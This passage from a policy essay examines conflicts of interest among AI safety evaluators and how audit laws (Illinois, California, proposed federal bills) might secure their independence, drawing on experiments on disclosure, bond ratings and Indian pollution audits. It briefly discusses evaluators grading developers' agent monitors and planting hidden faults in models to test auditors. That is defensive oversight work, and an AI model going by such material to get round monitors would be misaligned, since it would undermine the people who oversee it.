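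Goodfire's position raises harder questions about independence than Apollo's. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. At $5 billion, a 1% stake would be worth $50 million, about 100 times what the 5% investor in the Apollo calculation would gain from a rule on embedded evaluators. The chance of a sale to a developer could give an evaluator's shareholders a much stronger reason to please that developer than any law gives them to promote audits.

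The pilot soon led to a public dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in December that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. The nonprofit Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was too narrow to assess the claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

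Outsiders can't tell which side describes the scope correctly without seeing the agreement and OpenAI's messages. But the complaint was risky for Apollo. OpenAI has worked with it for years, could end the pilot or choose someone else for the next one, and is among the few companies that need this kind of evaluation. A firm that mainly wanted OpenAI's name on its website would have kept quiet. The dispute may help Apollo by persuading lawmakers that voluntary access isn't enough, but that benefit is distant and uncertain, while OpenAI could stop working with Apollo at once.

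Apollo's written policy on conflicts of interest is sensible within its scope. Apollo refuses pay that depends on results, refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. However, the published rules cover only evaluations, not asking lawmakers for regulation that would bring Apollo business.

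The most awkward overlap is between evaluation and monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 19 November 2026) proposed that embedded evaluators like Apollo should also test the monitors that developers build to watch their own agents. Apollo sells its own monitor, Watcher, so giving a developer's monitor a poor grade could help Apollo make a sale. If the developer then bought Watcher, Apollo would have to grade its own product the next time. California's AB 1405 forbids this in audits of compliance with state law, but no comparable rule covers a voluntary pilot.

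Apollo therefore has a documented and continuing interest in the rules it recommends. It disclosed part of that interest when it opened its post of 29 September by announcing that it was working to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument holds up well regardless of its motives, because people who own no part of the company reached the same conclusion. The allegations in the case are mostly about OpenAI's conduct. As for regulatory capture, there is no federal rule on embedded evaluators that Apollo could have captured, and California's ASSURE Act is only a bill.

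The important unknowns are what investors own and whether any frontier developer buys Watcher. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Apollo announced in January that it would first offer its monitoring product to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and some of those are developers it wants to evaluate. Under the letter's terms, Apollo would have to choose between selling those developers its main product and evaluating their models.

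## Safeguards that reduce the effect of a conflict of interest

Lawmakers can respond to a conflict of interest by requiring disclosure, removing the private interest, changing who chooses and pays the conflicted person, checking that person's work, or letting only licensed people do the work. Researchers have studied most of these safeguards outside AI, with students, accountants, bond-rating agencies and pollution auditors. Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular, but the evidence for it is discouraging. The best results came from a field experiment in India that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and checked their work. AI has far fewer qualified auditors and no settled measure of safety, so only parts of that scheme would work for it.

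### Disclosure

Disclosure lets listeners discount what an adviser with a conflict of interest tells them. This works only if they know how much to discount and the adviser doesn't respond by exaggerating more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results.

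The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others estimated its value after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and reading an adviser's suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accuracy, and in one group the advisers did too. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, but estimators in only one of those groups were told this in a note.

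| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50. Estimators made larger errors and seem to have earned less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply, or felt freer to mislead someone who knew about the conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both explanations.

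The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue them even when nobody had a reason to mislead, so inflated advice sometimes brought an estimate closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were less accurate. Cain therefore reports a follow-up with 261 people who estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but advisers with a conflict again exaggerated more when they had to disclose it, suggesting $255,394 on average with disclosure and $236,137 without.

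Some experiments have found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but argue that such experiments are often unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that requiring disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

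A legislative committee can check the advice it gets by asking for the evidence, hearing from opponents and calling the witness back. The students who learned that their adviser wanted a high figure couldn't check, because they weren't able to open the jar and count the coins. Disclosure mainly helps a committee decide what to check, so it has to arrive before the hearing. If senators had known in September 2026 that Apollo sold the evaluations and monitoring Marius Hobbhahn recommended, they could have asked which of his recommendations would bring Apollo customers.

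Disclosure helps much less when people have already heard a number. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The true figure was 281 million, and each student first saw a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. Similarly, a minister who reads that AI assurance will be a $276 billion market, then learns that an investor produced the forecast, may still think the market is enormous. Getting an independent estimate first would probably help more than a footnote about the investor.

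### Divestment and recusal

Divestment removes the financial gain, but people may stay loyal to a company after giving up its shares. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether working for a client changes what people privately believe.

In the first study, 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms judged five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Nine later withdrew their answers. The rest approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for the investor. The clients were fictional, and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had unusual reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited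 Enron.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising on the price of a fictional company, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation. They earned extra money if it was close to a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but on average those on each side thought it had changed their valuation by less than $1 million.

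Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, paid others according to how well their client did, and offered others the prospect of future business. The method of payment did not significantly affect the private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by about $5 million.

Divestment alone may not be enough, because these experiments suggest that an unpaid tie to a company can affect someone's judgement. Dan Hendrycks kept such a tie when he gave up his shares in Gray Swan but stayed on as an unpaid adviser. But the experiments don't show that money is harmless. Only 56 people acted as agents in the second experiment, split between three payment schemes, and they stood to gain a few dollars, whereas a founder's shares may be worth millions. Divestment also eliminates the danger that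 someone will knowingly shape a rule to make money from it, which the flat-fee agents could not do.

Divestment is expensive for experts because shares in a private start-up are hard to sell. A founder may have to give them away, and many founders would rather stop advising lawmakers. Requiring divestment is reasonable for people who draft a rule or hold public office, but requiring it of every witness would mostly reduce the number of experts who testify.

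Recusal is less demanding than selling the shares, because the expert keeps them but stays out of decisions that affect them. For example, the founder of a red-teaming company could explain to a committee how the testing works and leave legislative staff to decide whether a bill should require it. Recusal is harder for a fund like Juniper, which would gain from almost any audit law. Exceptions can also defeat the purpose of recusal. David Sacks's ethics waivers let him work on rules for industries in which he still had investments.

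Companies sometimes adopt a corporate structure meant to protect their mission. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss examines the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and is sceptical of them. He argues that outside directors with a public mission often lack the knowledge or bargaining power to resist founders and investors, even when they formally control the company. Investors can also get around a cap on their profits by doing business with the company in other ways. Becoming a public benefit corporation changes less than it seems, Weiss adds, because directors of an ordinary corporation can already give safety considerable weight. Apollo's mission directors have less formal power than the outside directors Weiss studied, since they hold only a third of the board seats.

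### Who pays and owns the assessor

Bond-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, only Moody's depended on fees from the companies it rated. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) measures how the change affected S&P's ratings, using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark.

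S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change, and the difference disappeared afterwards. Jiang and colleagues (2011) estimated in an earlier summary of the work, which covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That would have saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in the economy would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

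A higher rating from an agency paid by the company it rates can be just as accurate. The company may tell the agency more once it becomes a client, and more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers have tended to predict higher future profits. An AI developer might likewise show a hired auditor things it would not show an outsider. An audit law needs to preserve that access without making the auditor depend on the developer's goodwill.

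An assessor's owners, as well as its customers, can create a conflict of interest. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two had important investments. The difference was larger when the investment was larger or the shareholder had held it longer.

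Venture funds that own parts of both an auditor and a developer create the same problem, which can be severe when the developer is large. Suppose a fund owns 10% of an auditor worth $50 million and 0.1% of a developer worth $1 trillion. Its stake in the auditor is worth $5 million, and its stake in the developer is worth $1 billion. If a critical audit lowered the developer's value by half a percent, the fund would lose $5 million, as much as if the auditor had gone bankrupt. Even if the fund never mentioned this to the auditor, the auditor's managers would know that one of their shareholders also owned part of the developer.

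### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, certain polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

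Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Several reputable auditors had reduced or closed their auditing business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 factories in the sample, 233 entered the new scheme. The researchers assigned each of these an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent experts repeated the measurements from a random fifth of the auditors' visits, usually within days. In the second year, the most accurate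 auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings of particles in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the legal limit, but independent checks found only 19% there. Under the new scheme, auditors reported 39% in the band and the checks found 14%, so the gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25. Auditors were much more honest than before, though some apparently still reported what factories wanted.

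The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a standard measure of organic pollution in wastewater averaged about 150 milligrams per litre under the new scheme and about 300 under the old one. The proper audits and the checks together cost roughly $580 more per factory each year. Duflo and colleagues estimated the benefit at $7,275 per factory, but they considered both figures tentative and couldn't rule out that there was no net benefit to society.

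The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and checks together, so the experiment can't show which contributed most to the effect. A separate part of the experiment suggests that more scrutiny isn't enough. It more than doubled government inspections, from 1.39 to 3.14 a year per factory, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties. 3ie, which funded the research, reports that the regulator was changing its rules in response to the audit results, to make audits independent.

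### What carries over to AI audits

Gujarat had hundreds of factories, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. The market for frontier AI audits is much smaller. Suppose there are five developers and four qualified auditors, which gives 20 possible pairings. If each auditor sells monitoring or testing to two developers and can't audit its own customers, 12 pairings remain, and random assignment would still work. If each sells to four developers, only four pairings remain, so at least one developer has no eligible auditor. A strict independence rule could therefore make an audit law impossible to follow until more auditors enter the field or the existing ones stop selling to some developers.

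Central payment would be easier to transfer because it doesn't require many auditors. Developers could pay into a fund, and the state could choose the auditors and pay them from it. An auditor that wrote a harsh report would then have less reason to fear losing next year's work. The developer could still reward a friendly auditor by buying something else from it, so a central fund would also need a limit on other business between the two.

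Setting the fee would be harder. Duflo and colleagues could work out the cost of a pollution audit from the regulator's price list for taking and analysing samples, but nobody has an equivalent list for testing whether a model deceives people. A fee that was too low would drive out the most thorough auditors, as the market had in Gujarat, and one that was too high would attract firms with little to offer.

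The lack of a settled measure matters most when a second team checks an auditor's work. Two teams that test the same AI model could disagree in good faith because they chose different tests or because one found a prompt the other missed, whereas two teams that sample emissions from the same chimney within a week should get similar results. A second team can still check simpler things, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, whether repeating them on the same version of the model gives the same results, and whether the developer's records support the auditor's account.

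Planting faults could test an auditor more directly. Duflo and colleagues describe a proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought this would be impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to ask factories to pollute more. It is much more practical for AI, because a government laboratory could train a model with a hidden fault and give it to several auditors without ever releasing it publicly. The results would also help the state decide how much to trust audits of real models.

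Even an honest and competent auditor can assess only what the law or the contract covers. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo was also about the scope of an assessment, and paying Apollo from a public fund wouldn't have settled it.

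### Evaluators with and without fees

Some evaluators already try to limit their dependence on developers. Apollo charges fees but refuses pay that depends on results, and Transluce took no fee for its work inside OpenAI. METR says it has evaluated models without payment from their developers but has accepted free access and computing credits. AVERI, which campaigns for audits, is funded by donations.

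Refusing fees removes the danger that Jiang and colleagues found at S&P, where ratings rose for the customers who probably paid most. But a developer still controls access to its models, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may be unable to test the next one before release. The developer can also stop providing free computing credits, which are worth money.

An evaluator is best protected from conflicts of interest when it can survive without the developer's cooperation. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the organisation. This is true of few businesses that sell evaluations. But an organisation that doesn't need access may also have less of it, and much of what matters about a model's training is in the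 developer's private records.

Donor funding can also create conflicts of interest. AVERI's donors include the insurer AIUC, which could benefit if audits become more common. An evaluator funded by donations should therefore disclose its donors, just as one that charges fees should disclose its customers. Donations may also be too small and unpredictable to fund audits of every frontier developer each year.

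Pooled funding could reduce both problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 proposal quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggesting that government should fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and that evaluators should be largely free to publish criticism of a developer. Anthropic would itself be evaluated, so the proposal would reduce its own influence over evaluators.

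### Independence rules in the audit laws

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology define independence more strictly than most lawmakers do. Their joint report, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), calls an assessment "third-party" only if the assessor has no contract with the company. An outside auditor that the company hires is "second-party". By that definition, the yearly audits in Illinois will be second-party, because developers will hire the auditors. Groves and colleagues note that people often call both kinds independent.

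The table compares the two Californian laws and the Illinois law with two bills that lawmakers have not passed.

| Measure | Who chooses the assessor | Main protections for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no pay that depends on the result; the audit report must describe the auditor's conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | The client | Auditors must register and may not assess systems or controls they designed or operated for that client |
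| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an assessment | The state designates IVOs, which may charge market rates but must report funding changes that affect their independence |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer | No financial ties; the largest developers must use a licensed IVO, which can lose its licence over a bad assessment |
| ASSURE Act (bill) | The state | The state assigns embedded evaluators |

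None of the three laws that have passed adopts the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, in which someone other than the audited company chose the auditor. The Illinois ban on pay that depends on results is useful but limited, because a developer can pay the same fee whatever the report says and still hire a different auditor the following year. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the agents paid a flat fee were also biased.

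The Illinois ban on financial interests may also leave a gap for funds that own part of both the auditor and the developer. Lawmakers could close it by making auditors name every investor with more than, say, 5% of their shares, and by barring an audit if any of those investors also has a large stake in the developer. Whether a stake counts as large would need to depend on its dollar value, since even 0.1% of a leading developer can be worth more than an auditing firm. Such a rule might disqualify several of the best testers. For example, Sequoia owns shares in both OpenAI and the testing company Irregular, so Irregular might be unable to audit OpenAI.

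Illinois relies partly on disclosure to deal with remaining conflicts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each audit report must list the people who took part, any conflicts they have, and how the auditor manages those conflicts. State officials can see the full report, but developers only have to publish a summary of the findings, so a journalist or customer might never learn about a conflict. Officials are the better audience for these disclosures because they can question the auditor and look at the evidence.

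Laws can also limit how long an auditor serves a client, or make staff wait before moving between auditor and client. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that time limits are weak when clients choose their auditors. An auditor that has to leave one factory needs another to hire it, and factories would avoid an auditor known for being strict. A waiting period addresses the temptation to go easy on a developer in the hope of a well-paid job there. It could be a heavy burden in a field with so few employers, and it might deter some people from becoming auditors.

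### Licensing

A licence can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, and the threat of losing it can discourage dishonesty. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications alone do little to prevent dishonesty. Its auditors had degrees and up-to-date certificates, and the regulator could withdraw a certificate for false reporting. But to use that power, the regulator had to know which reports were false, and few reports were checked before the experiment.

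In AI, experts also disagree about what a licence should require. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or study AI assurance. The interviewees wanted assurance professionals to understand technology, law and risk management, but they disagreed about how much of each was needed and who should issue certificates. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification isn't "a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, so that someone who audits hiring software wouldn't need the same training as someone who tests for biological weapons risks. They also recommend that assurance professionals develop shared ethical norms, which can cover situations that no rule anticipates.

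Business groups in California, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, have asked for certified auditors with clear standards and described the present AI auditing industry as almost non-existent. Bramwell made a similar complaint about Illinois. The criticism is fair, but if lawmakers require no audits until the profession matures, few people will have a reason to join it. A state could start by issuing temporary licences and testing whether auditors find deliberately planted faults, then set permanent requirements once it knew which auditors had found them.

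People who want licences shouldn't have the final say over conflict-of-interest rules. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which professionals, especially financial planners, were biased when judging such rules for their own field. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, still thought professionals should help write them. California's working groups under SB 813 will include engineers from AI companies, who know where an auditor could hide a problem but may also sincerely believe that people like them don't need a strict rule.

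### A checklist for legislators

Before hearing from an expert with a stake in the outcome, a legislator can ask for the following. The easier requests make sense for almost any witness.

| Request | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A written list of the witness's shares, customers, funders and board seats, several days before the hearing | A few hours of work and some loss of privacy; the witness may feel freer to exaggerate |
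| An independent estimate of any important figure, before anyone reads the witness's own | Staff time or a consultant's fee; the British government's market study had a contract value of £159,725 |
| The evidence behind the main claims, in confidence if publishing it would be dangerous | Staff who can understand it, and some risk of a leak |
| A second opinion from someone who gains nothing from the proposal | Delay; the second expert may know less about the newest models |
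| Technical advice from the witness, but drafting by someone else | The drafters may misunderstand the advice and require a test that doesn't work |
| Divestment by anyone who will draft the rule or enforce it | Some of the best-qualified people will refuse the job |

Committees should be most cautious about asking experts to sell their shares, because perhaps a few hundred people in the world know how to test a frontier model well, and many of them own shares in the companies they work for. A committee that only wants to learn how such tests fail can hear from these people without asking them to sell.

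If a witness wants compulsory audits, the committee can ask whether they would still support the bill if the state chose the auditors, set their fees and had another team repeat a fifth of the work. With ten audits a year at $2 million each, repeating two in full would add $4 million, or 20%, to the cost. An honest auditor might well accept these terms, since the checks would expose competitors that do careless work. An auditor that objected might have a good reason, such as a fee too low to pay for proper testing, so the committee should ask why.
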